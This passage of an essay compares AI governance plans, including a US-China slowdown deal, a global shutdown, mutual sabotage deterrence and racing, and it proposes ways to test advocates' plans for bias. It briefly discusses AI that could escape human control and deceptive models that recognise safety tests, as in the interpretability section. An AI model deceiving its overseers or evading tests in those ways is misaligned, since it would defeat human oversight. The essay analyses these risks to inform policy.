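A government can also leave the deal openly. The race would then resume with all the chips built up during the slowdown, which is Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" worry. On Gan's assumptions, three years of growth would give the world 64 times as much compute and make research eight times as fast. Work that took a year before the pause would then take about six weeks, leaving people less time to notice mistakes than if they had never paused.

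The team deliberately let chips accumulate. AI can improve through more compute or better methods. Governments can count chips and destroy them if necessary, but nobody can take back a method once it is widely known. In the discussion of Davidson's essay at Forethought, the research organisation that published it, one reader similarly argued that relying on better software would be worse than relying on more hardware, because software progress is harder to predict and harder for regulators to control.

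The AI Futures Project's answer to the stockpile is that humanity, under Plan A, "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could wreck or disable the other's new data centres, so neither could abandon the deal and race ahead with the chips it had built up. This threat may be more credible than Gan's, because the injured country could carry it out without joining a race it thinks would be deadly.

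The other government still has to act in time. The same reader at Forethought said it was unclear how fast a country that broke the deal could gain a decisive advantage. If that took a year, the other government could investigate and negotiate before destroying anything, but if it took a month, leaders might have to decide based on an early and uncertain report, and both countries could lose most of their AI over a false alarm.

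Each country also has a reason to make its own chips harder to destroy. Another reader suggested that many smaller sites would be safer than a few huge data centres, because one attack wouldn't disable everything. But spreading the chips out would weaken the threat that is supposed to keep the country in the deal, and inspectors would have many more places to watch.

Mutual destruction could even make a covert project more attractive. A hidden stock of 500,000 chips is only 0.25% of the world's 200 million, but if both countries destroyed nearly all their declared chips, it could be among the largest left. A government with a secret reserve would lose less than its rival, so it might be less careful to avoid a crisis. The team needs to estimate these risks together, because each safeguard looks better if the other one works.

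The Forethought reader also asked whether to slow chip production. In Gan's model, if compute stopped growing during the pause, the catch-up time would no longer shrink, and no stockpile would build up. Economic growth would probably be slower, and chip makers, who might have supported Plan A or ignored it, would become opponents. A covert project's chips would also make up a larger share of the world's total than if production had continued.

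Good enough monitoring could solve many of the problems that involve secrecy, but a country can also withdraw from a deal openly. Friedman argues that monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but can't give that state a reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders, technology and relative power change.

### Opponents at home

Many of the pressures to leave a deal come from domestic politics, and Plan A largely removes them by assuming that America makes good choices. A test of whether the plan would survive has to include the people who would oppose it.

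The leading AI companies might resist because they would have to give up both their research secrets and their lead. A company could sincerely want governments to be able to slow AI down, as OpenAI and Anthropic have broadly said they do, and still fight the rule that makes it publish its research. Its best strategy is probably to support the deal in public and lobby for an exemption.

If the companies win that exemption, the deal is worth less to China, which was supposed to accept it partly to gain access to American research. Outsiders also can't check how the companies train their models. The companies can thus put China's acceptance at risk without defeating Plan A. The president could offer China something else, but members of Congress who disliked the original terms might dislike the new ones more.

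Some people will oppose any slowdown on principle. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects loud objections from accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and names the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen. He answers that progress under Plan A, though slowed, would still be faster than they imagine. Cowen hopes for double-digit economic growth in the 2030s, and Alexander says Plan A would bring triple-digit growth. He also says it would bring a cure for cancer by 2035, while Andreessen might want one by 2050.

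This could persuade someone who shares the team's view of what AI can do. Someone who expects much less from AI would see heavy regulation and no reason to expect the reward. It also doesn't address investors in the leading company, who may prefer a large share of a smaller economy to a small share of a bigger one.

Political parties can undo the deal more directly. Between the signing in 2029 and the handover in 2040, Americans would elect a president in 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 20 percent chance of producing a president who withdrew, the chance of at least one withdrawal would be 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. The team puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at 48 percent. To fit that estimate, everything else that could damage the deal, including Chinese politics, cheating and disputes over the rules, would need a combined chance of less than 20 percent.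 The 20 percent chance of withdrawal is only a guess, but a reviewer can ask the team what figure it used.

The deal would hurt some voters before it helped them. In Plan A, AI eventually takes over most office work and the government shares the proceeds with the public, but Americans don't receive large payments until the early 2030s. People who lose work before then could vote against the deal. Paying them earlier would help, but the government would need to find the money before AI had produced most of the growth.

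People who live near new industrial sites may also object. *Introducing Plan A* describes a partial answer in which the fastest AI-driven growth is confined to special economic zones that all the countries monitor. This would keep the largest factories away from most homes, but some people would still live near the zones, and local officials would have to agree to host them.

Some voters would think the deal too strict, and others would think it too weak because companies could still build data centres and train AI. Both groups could vote for a candidate who promised to cancel it. A plan to race would also have to contend with the second group, along with anyone who lost their job sooner because nobody had slowed down.

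One way to protect the deal would be to have the Senate ratify it as a treaty, which takes a two-thirds majority and so usually needs support from both parties. The Senate ratified the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, and the United States stayed in it through changes of president until it expired, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Two cases can't show how much ratification helps, and a president might still withdraw from a treaty. Requiring ratification would also let 34 senators block the deal, which could make Plan A less likely to start even if it helped the plan last longer.

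## Checking whether the advocate chose the route to fit the policy

A plan's author usually has a favourite policy, and may have picked the assumptions that lead to it. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, raised this problem when he criticised Plan A, writing that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answered that it is very hard to do this and keep the scenario coherent. The team often wrote up an idea it liked, found that it contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two.

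Writing out the details does remove contradictions, but it usually leaves more than one coherent story. China could accept the deal in one story and refuse it in another, and neither would contradict itself. The author still has to choose, so a reviewer needs some further tests:

- Do all the uncertain assumptions lean the same way? An author without a favourite would sometimes settle a close question in a way that hurt the plan.
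- Would the author accept the same step in a rival's plan? If inspectors can't verify a treaty that someone else proposes, they can't verify the author's treaty either.
- Does the advice change when the forecast does? An author whose policy follows from the evidence should be able to name some evidence that would change it.

The first test applies to Alexander's argument in *Introducing Plan A* about how long to delay superintelligence. He gives four reasons to end the delay within a few decades at most, and all four fit Plan A's schedule. But the treaties he cites to show that deals collapse would fit almost any schedule. Someone who wanted a 30-year pause could cite the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and someone who wanted no deal at all could cite the Iran deal, which lasted barely two years. Alexander admits that one of his reasons, that other dangers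 such as nuclear war continue in the meantime, would allow a slightly longer delay.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a good example of the third test from the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the detonation went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Alexander also passes the third test, because he writes that if AI is only on track for a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

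Advice can also stay the same for a good reason. Vitalik Buterin supports work on secure hardware and protection against pandemics because he doesn't know whether superintelligence is near, and thinks this work is worth doing either way. An author whose advice never changes should be able to show, as he does, that it makes sense under each forecast.

### What a motive can show

Almost everyone who argues about Plan A has a motive. Google DeepMind would have to publish its research under the plan, and Krier jokes that as "an evil lab employee" he would of course object. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year writing the plan. A motive is a reason to check someone's claims more carefully, especially claims the reader has to take on trust, but it doesn't show who is right.

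Suppose a neutral expert would endorse 80 percent of workable plans and 20 percent of unworkable ones. A reader who thinks a plan is equally likely to be workable or unworkable should become 80 percent confident that it is workable after hearing this expert endorse it. If an advocate would endorse 90 percent of workable plans and 60 percent of unworkable ones, the advocate's endorsement should raise the same reader's confidence to only 60 percent. But if the advocate publishes a calculation that anyone can repeat, and it holds up, it is as good as the same calculation from a neutral expert. The remaining concern is which calculations the advocate left out.

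People often skip the checking and argue about the motive. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz notes that people who compare controls on compute to dictatorship mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. He suspects that those who want to worry about governments choose to doubt it. Some may, but there is also an innocent explanation, since anyone who doubts superintelligence will see the drawbacks of the controls and none of the benefits.

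In the comments below the reply to Krier, one of Plan A's authors guessed that nearly all of their disagreement with Krier was about whether superintelligence is real. Another commenter answered that they very much believed in superintelligence and were still sceptical of the plan. Even if the guess about Krier is right, his objections about state power still need an answer.

An advocate's history can make a claim more credible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began as a centre for technical alignment research and started moving towards policy work in 2023, because it had come to believe that researchers were not on track to solve alignment in time. This was an awkward conclusion for an organisation that had tried to solve it. But MIRI has since made a worldwide shutdown its stated objective, so its newer claims about alignment need the same checking as anyone else's.

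### Which plan suits which conditions

The AI Futures Project's five plans look best under different conditions, and each has a step that its supporters tend to pass over quickly.

| Plan | When it looks best | What its supporters have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| A: slow down under a deal with China | Alignment takes several years | Why both governments would keep the deal that long |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | The United States needs time and China won't cooperate | Why China wouldn't recover or retaliate |
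| C: spend part of the lead on safety | Alignment takes months | Why the leader would slow down with a rival close behind |
| D: race at close to full speed | Alignment is easy | What the winner does next |
| S: shut down frontier AI | Alignment takes decades | Why every country would comply for decades |

Most of the middle column depends on how hard alignment is. Since nobody knows, people can easily assume whatever level of difficulty supports the plan they already prefer.

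A comparison can also favour one plan by how it treats failure. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares a global halt with a US national project, light regulation and mutual threats of sabotage. It rates each plan's risk of loss of control of AI, misuse, war and a lasting bad regime. The halt, which MIRI favours, has the lowest or joint-lowest rating on all four risks, while the national project is rated high on three.

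MIRI lists "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks, but this doesn't seem to affect the risk ratings. An attempted halt could fail and leave countries racing, or start a war when someone enforced it. The national project's ratings do reflect what could go wrong in the attempt. A fair comparison would rate every plan as an attempt that might fail. The halt might still rate better, but probably not by as much.

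### Slowdown or shutdown

Plan A depends on alignment being hard enough to require a deal but easy enough for researchers to solve before the deal fails. Supporters of Plan S disagree with the AI Futures Project on both points.

Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement for a halt, accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might well be too short. They call relying on AI to do the alignment research an "irresponsible gamble", because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. They want governments to be ready to halt for decades. They are optimistic that strong inspections and political will could stop countries from breaking the agreement, though they admit it might fail.

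The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about alignment and doubts that a total halt would last. The two disagreements combine like this:

| | Deals last about ten years | Deals can last for decades |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment takes several years | Plan A works | Either works, and Plan A brings the benefits sooner |
| Alignment takes decades | Neither works | Plan S works |

How hard alignment is and how long governments keep agreements are separate questions, but each group's answers to both favour its own plan. This pattern fails the first test, though wishful thinking may not be the cause. Someone who thought that alignment would take decades and that deals last ten years would have no plan to publish, so people who compare only the published plans could overlook that combination (the bottom left square), which may be the true one.

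*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* sensibly concludes from the dispute that when experts make confident estimates that differ this much, the field probably doesn't understand the problem yet. The post recommends working hard on alignment while slowing AI progress as much as possible. It presents this as a compromise, but it assumes that a shutdown isn't really an option, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

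A rough calculation shows how much depends on durability. The team estimates that Plan A's deal has a 52 percent chance of holding for ten years. If Plan S failed at the same yearly rate, it would have a 14 percent chance (0.52³) of lasting thirty years. Even if thirty years were certain to be enough to solve alignment, Plan S would be the better choice only if researchers under Plan A had less than a 27 percent chance of solving it in ten.

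But with a 2 percent chance of failure each year, Plan S would have a 55 percent chance of lasting thirty years. It would then beat Plan A even if ten years were certain to be enough. This calculation leaves out the costs of waiting and any gains from a deal that fails partway. Still, both sides could make their dispute much clearer by publishing a yearly risk for each plan and explaining how they chose it.

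Better algorithms are one reason to expect the yearly risk to rise. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need about two, and inspectors would be very unlikely to find it. Scher and colleagues therefore propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence. If the ban slowed this progress tenfold, the project would still need about 3,700 chips after thirty years. A long halt therefore depends heavily on stopping research, which is harder to inspect than a data centre.

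The second test catches an objection that people usually make against only one of the plans. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* bases its worry about stockpiled chips on compute growing about a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A, and another hundredfold by 2040. But a reader who replied to the AI Futures Project pointed out that Plan S in *AI 2040* also lets chip factories keep expanding, though slowly. If a shutdown failed after several decades, the race could restart with far more compute than if there had been no shutdown. The reader suggested reducing the number of chips and factories instead, which would make Plan S safer but harder to win support for.

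In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one commenter prefers Plan S because Plan A is more complicated and can fail in more places. Another answers that no deal to stop all AI progress can last forever. Both are right. Counting steps doesn't show which plan is more likely to fail, because Plan S has fewer steps but governments have to keep repeating the hardest one for much longer.

### Deterrence

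Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries restrain each other through threats. Any country that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and in the worst case by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

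They reject a voluntary moratorium partly because a treaty without verification would be "toothless", since each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. Their own plan also depends on detecting secret work, because a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend inspections, an agreed ladder of escalation and promises not to fortify data centres. They also hope for AI inspectors that could check a site without revealing its secrets, which they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". Supporters of a treaty could propose using the same inspectors to verify it.

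Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. Spies can watch a rival without its consent, and the threat of sabotage gives each country a reason to admit inspectors. A treaty backed only by promises has neither advantage. But these advantages help only if the spies see enough, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

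In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage before they let a rival gain an insurmountable advantage. This holds only if governments believe that such an advantage is possible. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford identifies the argument's first premise as the claim that whoever reaches superintelligence first could dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. A government that doubted this would have little reason to risk a war over a data centre.

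*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the plan also needs AI companies' security to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see the companies' progress and sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that companies can keep out terrorists but not rival governments, which is exactly what their plan requires.

This looks suspicious, but they give reasons that others can check. Chinese nationals make up at least 10% of the researchers at most American AI companies, so shutting out Chinese intelligence would mean losing many of them. A buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build. The assumption is convenient but fairly well supported for now, though better security tools could weaken that support.

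Plan A relies on a similar threat. In a reply to the AI Futures Project, Hendrycks complained that the team had used the idea without crediting him and his co-authors. An objection to the threat in one plan usually applies to the other. For example, both plans are weaker if leaders would be too afraid of war to bomb a data centre.

### What the winner of a race does next

The essayist Gwern Branwen asks people who want to win the AI race what the winner does next. Suppose an American company builds superintelligence six months before anyone in China. If it does nothing with the lead, China has superintelligence six months later. If it spends the six months on safety, China still builds superintelligence, and perhaps a dangerous system. To make the victory last, the company has to stop everyone else from building superintelligence.

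*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes this among seven challenges for a US national project. The project would also have to stay ahead, prevent terrorists from getting its AI, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, and prevent anyone in the US from using the AI to seize power. A supporter of racing who describes only how to stay ahead has addressed only one of the seven challenges.

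To stop everyone else, the winner would need to find every serious foreign project, including the hidden ones, and force governments to give them up. The winner would face the same inspection problem as a treaty, but with less cooperation. So anyone who rejects a deal because China would cheat should explain how the winner would catch China cheating. A superintelligence might be able to do it, but only if it were aligned, and a race leaves little time to make sure of that. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who let AI improve itself at full speed would most likely lose control of it.

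Supporters of racing can also fail the third test. They may say that the United States has to speed up to stay in front when China is close behind, but also that the United States has to press its advantage when China falls back. A better argument would state how large a lead would allow the United States to slow down, and what risk of disaster would be too high to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control, which is tens of thousands of times Compton's limit.

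Racing might still be the least bad choice if China refused every deal and a Chinese victory would be terrible. But supporters of racing would have to compare a Chinese victory with the risks of an American one, including the risks in the years after it. Plans B and C raise a similar question, because sabotage and a large lead both only gain time, and a few extra months help little unless somebody has a good use for them.

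### Muddling through

Krier would rather rely on the trial and error that societies have always used, with precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He argues that people have to develop a technology to understand it, and that the world would be far worse off if it had paused AI at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He also compares Plan A to "a highly leveraged bet", because it piles one disputed assumption on another and then recommends drastic measures.

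The team agrees with him about learning. It says a pause at a low level of capability would slow safety research, so Plan A lets AI keep improving until it matches top experts. The team even calls Plan A the most plausible way for muddling through to succeed, because it thinks the plan would give people ten more years to make and correct mistakes, compared with a few months at most under the other plans.

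The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much time people will have and whether they could recover from a mistake. Krier makes an exception for engineered diseases, presumably because a single mistake could be disastrous. He treats AI differently because he doesn't expect a sudden, uncontrollable leap and doubts that superintelligence has to be a single agent with drives of its own. His advice thus depends on a forecast, and someone who thought that forecast 80 percent likely to be right would still need to ask him what muddling through would involve in the other 20 percent.

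Krier's objection to piling up assumptions also applies to his own approach. For trial and error to work, problems have to show up early, companies have to fix them even when that costs money, and governments have to respond neither too late nor too harshly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* reports finding no credible story in which light regulation stays stable for long, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces. If that is right, trial and error could lead to the kind of state power that Krier most wants to avoid.

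The team also applies its standards unevenly. Krier warns that the equipment for monitoring data centres could help a government repress people. The team replies by asking how Plan A gives the government any more power than it already has. But in the comments below that reply, one of the plan's authors accepts that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to misuse it.

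The reply also says that Krier is in practice advocating something like Plan D. But he accepts that governments could demand much more openness from AI companies, and that carefully designed regulation can be useful. Calling his position Plan D makes it easier to dismiss, because the team has already argued at length against that plan. He could prevent this by stating which rules he would support and when.

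### Interpretability research

Researchers can have favoured conclusions too, because they have usually spent years on one approach and would like it to matter. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), the researcher Neel Nanda collected about twenty ways that interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, might make advanced AI safer. For example, it might help people catch a model that is deceiving them, give regulators something to inspect, or show whether the failures people fear occur.

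Such a long list could mean that the research is useful for many things, or that people liked the research first and looked for reasons afterwards. A reviewer can't tell which is true from the number of reasons, so they need to check, for each one, whether the method would work and whether something simpler would work as well.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, went through the list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that using interpretability to catch a deceptive AI was not yet feasible and that other methods suited most of the goals better. He also thought nobody knew clearly what complete success would look like, a concern similar to Gwern's question about racing. The same questions apply to the alternatives. For instance, researchers who test a model's behaviour may also miss a deceptive AI if it recognises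 the test.

Nanda and Segerie were mostly arguing about what future tools could do. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, published a more direct test in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Many interpretability researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features in the hope that each will match an idea people can understand. The team used them to detect harmful requests, including kinds that had not appeared in training. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better.

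The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from fully reverse-engineering models. It would instead choose specific safety problems and measure whether its methods helped solve them.

This is a good example of advice changing with the evidence, especially since the team had invested heavily in the older approach. A suspicious reader could object that the researchers stayed in the same field after dropping their original reasons for it. Readers can test that objection by checking whether the team keeps comparing its methods with simpler ones and abandons those that perform worse. The result also came from one kind of task, and sparse autoencoders may be more useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

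If a pathway includes a step such as "interpretability tools detect deception by 2032", a reviewer can ask for the same kind of comparison. The planner should name the tool, the cases of deception it has detected and the simplest method it beat, not just list possible benefits.

### Motivated pessimism

People can also want a plan to look hopeless. A critic may enjoy being the realist, or may want an excuse to do nothing or to keep building AI.

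Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was a more innocent version of this. He mistook a hard problem for an unrealistic plan. To show that the plan was bad, he needed to compare it with other plans for the same problem. A plan with a 10 percent chance of success sounds unrealistic, but it is still the best option if the alternatives have a 5 percent chance. Hobbhahn now hopes for more plans of this kind, especially from the people determined to build advanced AI.

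Tyler John, who works on verification technology, said he had reacted the same way and still wanted "more nimble plans". This is fair, because someone can accept that a problem is hard and still look for a plan that needs less luck.

Buterin says every plan he has seen for superintelligence is naive, and the choice may be between "naive and naive squared". He observes that people who call Plan A naive about cooperation between countries often don't think it naive to assume superintelligence will turn out well by default. So he is inclined to be lenient with people who at least try to write a plan.

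His view can also be misused, because someone with a bad plan can say that every plan is naive and the others are no better. But Buterin's joke about squaring implies that some plans are more naive than others, so somebody still has to compare them. Mowshowitz is somewhat reassured that critics attack Plan A from opposite directions, for being too fast and too slow, or too focused on the race and not focused enough. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a bad compromise could also draw criticism from both sides.

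Advocates are often pessimistic about whichever step a rival's plan needs. Supporters of a shutdown tend to be pessimistic about alignment and more optimistic about governments, while supporters of racing tend to be the reverse. A reviewer can check a pessimistic estimate the same way as an optimistic one, by asking for a number, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change it.

The writer Ramez Naam, who thinks Plan A would lead to authoritarian government, has partly done this by saying he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very quickly, escape human control and plausibly want to do harm. Mowshowitz doubts that Naam would, because in his experience people who ask for such evidence keep raising the standard. Naam could answer him by writing down now which result would be enough.

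## Having others test the pathway

An author can apply every check described so far to their own pathway and still be too generous at each step. Other people have different hopes, or at least different blind spots. The author can get their help in several ways, each good at finding a different kind of fault.

| Method | What it can expose | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario scrutiny: an advocate writes a detailed story in which the policy works | Vague steps and contradictions | Weeks or months of writing | Assumptions the writer doesn't notice |
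| Tabletop exercise: players act for countries and companies | Moves by opponents | A day of many experts' time | Slow changes, and whatever the organiser decides in advance |
| Paid critic | Weak arguments and bad framing | A fee, and late changes to the draft | Beliefs the critic shares with the author |
| Premortem: planners assume the plan has failed and explain why | Worries people have kept to themselves | An hour or two | Failures nobody in the room can imagine |
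| Public forecasts of the plan's milestones | Overconfident odds | Careful wording, then years of waiting | Steps that are hard to define |

A planner with one free afternoon should probably start with a premortem. A tabletop exercise is worth running only once the plan is specific enough that players know what they are allowed to do.

### Scenario scrutiny

In scenario scrutiny, an advocate tries to write a plausible, concrete story in which their policy makes the world better. The AI Futures Project considers it a serious warning sign if the advocate can't. It compares the story to the blueprint a construction firm has to submit with its bid. A good blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but a client would be foolish not to ask for one.

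The group lists six weaknesses that writing a story can reveal:

- Applause lights: the proposal is mostly an appeal to values that nobody objects to. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may discover, on trying to describe it, that they have no idea who would vote on what.
- Bad analogies: retraining programmes are a common response to automation, because displaced workers have moved to new jobs in the past. If AI did all knowledge work, office workers would have to move to manual jobs, and AI researchers would soon be building robots to do those too.
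- Unexamined consequences: the policy reaches its goal and the advocate hasn't thought about what happens next. Gwern's question about what the winner of a race does is the standard example.
- Optimistic assumptions: for no stated reason, someone doesn't pursue their own interests. For instance, a government that was racing signs a treaty and never looks for a way out of it.
- Inconsistencies: two parts of the plan contradict each other, as when the Plan A team needed a verified pause before the verification technology existed.
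- Missing what's important: the policy works but doesn't affect the main problem.

The group's example of the last weakness is laws that make AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues, but it loses the lead if it stops. Liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to help with this choice.

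Supporters of liability could fairly answer that they are worried about people misusing AI, or that they only promised a modest improvement. The AI Futures Project accepts both answers. It suggests a different test for modest policies. The advocate looks for a story where the policy makes a difference, then asks how likely that story is and how much they had to change their expected future to produce it.

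#### Is the world in equilibrium?

The group recommends looking for optimistic assumptions by asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium. A world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing and the limits they face.

A writer can apply this by stopping the story at some date and going through the actors one by one. Suppose ten countries have agreed to keep their AI below a certain level, with no inspections. Each would gain by going slightly over the limit while the others respected it, so the story isn't in equilibrium. The writer then has to add inspections, let some countries cheat, or explain why none do. Real governments do miss opportunities, through ignorance or because their departments can't agree. The group allows for this but wants the reason written down.

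One reader objected that the test is useless for leaders like Donald Trump, who may act from ego or on a whim. The reader expected that an insult from Xi on national television would change American AI policy enormously without changing American interests. If the writer counted pride among a leader's interests, almost any behaviour would be in equilibrium and the test would find no problems. It seems better to write one version in which the leader does the sensible thing and another in which they don't, and check whether the plan still works in the second.

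#### The costs

The AI Futures Project admits four costs:

- Readers get hung up on specifics. It would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so a story presents certain and doubtful events in the same way. It also doesn't show which details the plan depends on.
- A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and busy officials may need the list as well.
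- Writers can gain false confidence. Having described so much in detail, they feel surer of everything, including the parts they skipped over.
- Writers can become too attached to one future. Even their best guess may be unlikely, so a policy should also work in many others.

The group thinks writing a scenario still leaves people less confused than arguing in the abstract, and that outside readers can find the confusion that remains. This is plausible, but it is the judgement of people who write scenarios for a living. Carroll's election experiment suggests that the false confidence is real, and the writer will find it hard to notice. Writers can reduce the other drawbacks by keeping the story short, and the group says even one page is better than nothing.

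### Can authors catch their own bias?

Scenario scrutiny is best at catching contradictions, because noticing them doesn't depend much on what the writer wants. If inspectors use a device in 2029 that engineers finish in 2031, the writer will probably notice, however fond they are of the plan. Scenario scrutiny is much worse at catching optimistic assumptions, because the same writer who assumed that China would keep the deal also judges whether keeping it fits China's incentives.

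An author can test a pathway by giving the story to other people partway through. For Plan A, three outsiders could each read a description of the world in 2031 and write what happens next, without knowing how the original continues. If the deal collapses by 2034 in all three versions but survives to 2040 in the author's, the author would need to explain the difference. The outsiders may just be more pessimistic, but their stories would still show which event they expected to break the deal.

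Authors can also test the plan against scenarios that someone else wrote. GO-Science, the UK Government Office for Science, built its 2030 scenarios with the AI Security Institute and experts from outside government, and hopes that all departments will use them as a shared baseline. An author who uses them can't choose starting conditions that suit the plan. The scenarios only reach 2030, so they would test only the first steps of a plan like Plan A.

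### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, each player takes a role, such as the American president, the Chinese government or the head of an AI company, and an organiser decides what happens as a result of the players' actions. The AI Futures Project, which ran about 25 of these exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, says its exercise produces stories that are roughly in equilibrium because the players pursue their roles' goals. Each player spends the whole day thinking about what one actor wants, so the exercise is less likely to overlook an actor's goals than a lone author who has to imagine them all.

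There is some evidence that acting out a conflict helps people predict how it will end. In 2002 Kesten Green published a comparison of ways to forecast the outcomes of real disputes, which were disguised so that people wouldn't recognise them. Students who played the parties reached the actual outcome roughly six times in ten, while game theorists who only read the descriptions were right about a third of the time. Each dispute had only a few parties and a known ending, so the result may not extend to a decade of AI development.

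The main drawback is how much of people's time it takes. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the office that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet brought together people from government, universities and business for a full day of AI scenarios. They didn't settle much. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning, though it also recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

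The result of an exercise also depends on what its players know. If Americans play the Chinese government, it will behave as Americans expect it to. The organiser has even more influence, because they decide whether the inspectors find the hidden chips and whether the new AI is aligned. If the organiser works for the group that wrote the plan, the group's optimism can still affect these rulings. A group testing its own pathway should therefore let a critic make the most important rulings, or run the exercise twice with opposite rulings.

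Organisers shouldn't treat the results as odds. If a deal held in six runs out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, even if the game were a perfect copy of the world. But a single run can reveal a countermove. If the player representing China finds a way to delay every inspection by a month without breaking any rule, the planners can change the rules to prevent it, whether or not another player would have thought of it.

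### Paid critics

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo to work part-time for about a year as a consultant on Plan A, mostly finding faults in the scenario and suggesting improvements. The team then asked him to write up his remaining objections, to appear at the same time as the plan. He warned readers not to consider him fully unbiased, because he had been working for the team, but added that the team hadn't reviewed what he wrote.

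This arrangement is better than most. Ngo had time to understand the plan, saw it early enough for the team to change it, and couldn't be stopped by the team from publishing what it had rejected. It also matters that he disagreed with the team from the start. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, a devil's advocate assigned to argue against the majority stimulated less original thinking than someone who really held the minority view. People may discount an objection if they know that the speaker would have made it anyway.

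Ngo says that the team addressed only some of his criticisms, but he doesn't say which. The team didn't adopt the most visible parts of his advice. The plan still has its dates, including the one in the title, as well as the quick handover to AI systems and the assumption that the two countries will race. The team partly met two of his points by adding a supplement that separates goals from realistic details and by mentioning a version of the plan that starts with domestic regulation. Kokotajlo's later view that such regulation would probably come first is close to Ngo's argument that a treaty would be sturdier if it rested on existing domestic rules, though Ngo may not have been the one who persuaded him.

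Kokotajlo rejected outright another criticism from Ngo, that the team had been too uncritical about a sudden leap in AI capabilities. He answered that he had been making public predictions about AI's progress and effects since 2021. Some had been too high, notably on AI-powered persuasion, but others had been too low, such as those on AI companies' revenue. An author can reasonably overrule a paid critic for this kind of reason.

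Readers would learn more if authors published a log of each criticism, with what they did about it and why. An author could accept 15 of a critic's 20 objections and seem open-minded, yet leave the plan unchanged because all 15 were about wording and the other five were about steps the plan depends on.

Even a good critic will miss errors they share with the author. Ngo knows the AI safety field well and has argued with its members for years, which made him useful on framing and politics. A Chinese diplomat or a retired arms inspector would presumably find other faults. A group that can get only one critic should choose someone who knows a lot about the step it is least sure of and who prefers a different plan.

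### Premortems

Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the premortem, wanted to make it easier for people to voice doubts about a plan they were supposed to support. In a premortem, the leader tells everyone that the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. For Plan A, the leader might say that it is 2036, the deal has collapsed and both countries are racing again. Someone who would never have said the deal was fragile can then explain why it collapsed without seeming disloyal.

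Klein supported the method with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. *The premortem* quotes his claim that imagining that an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This overstates the result, because Mitchell and colleagues counted and classified the reasons people gave for an event, and a longer list doesn't necessarily contain more correct reasons. They found that people gave more reasons because they treated the event as certain, not because they looked back on it.

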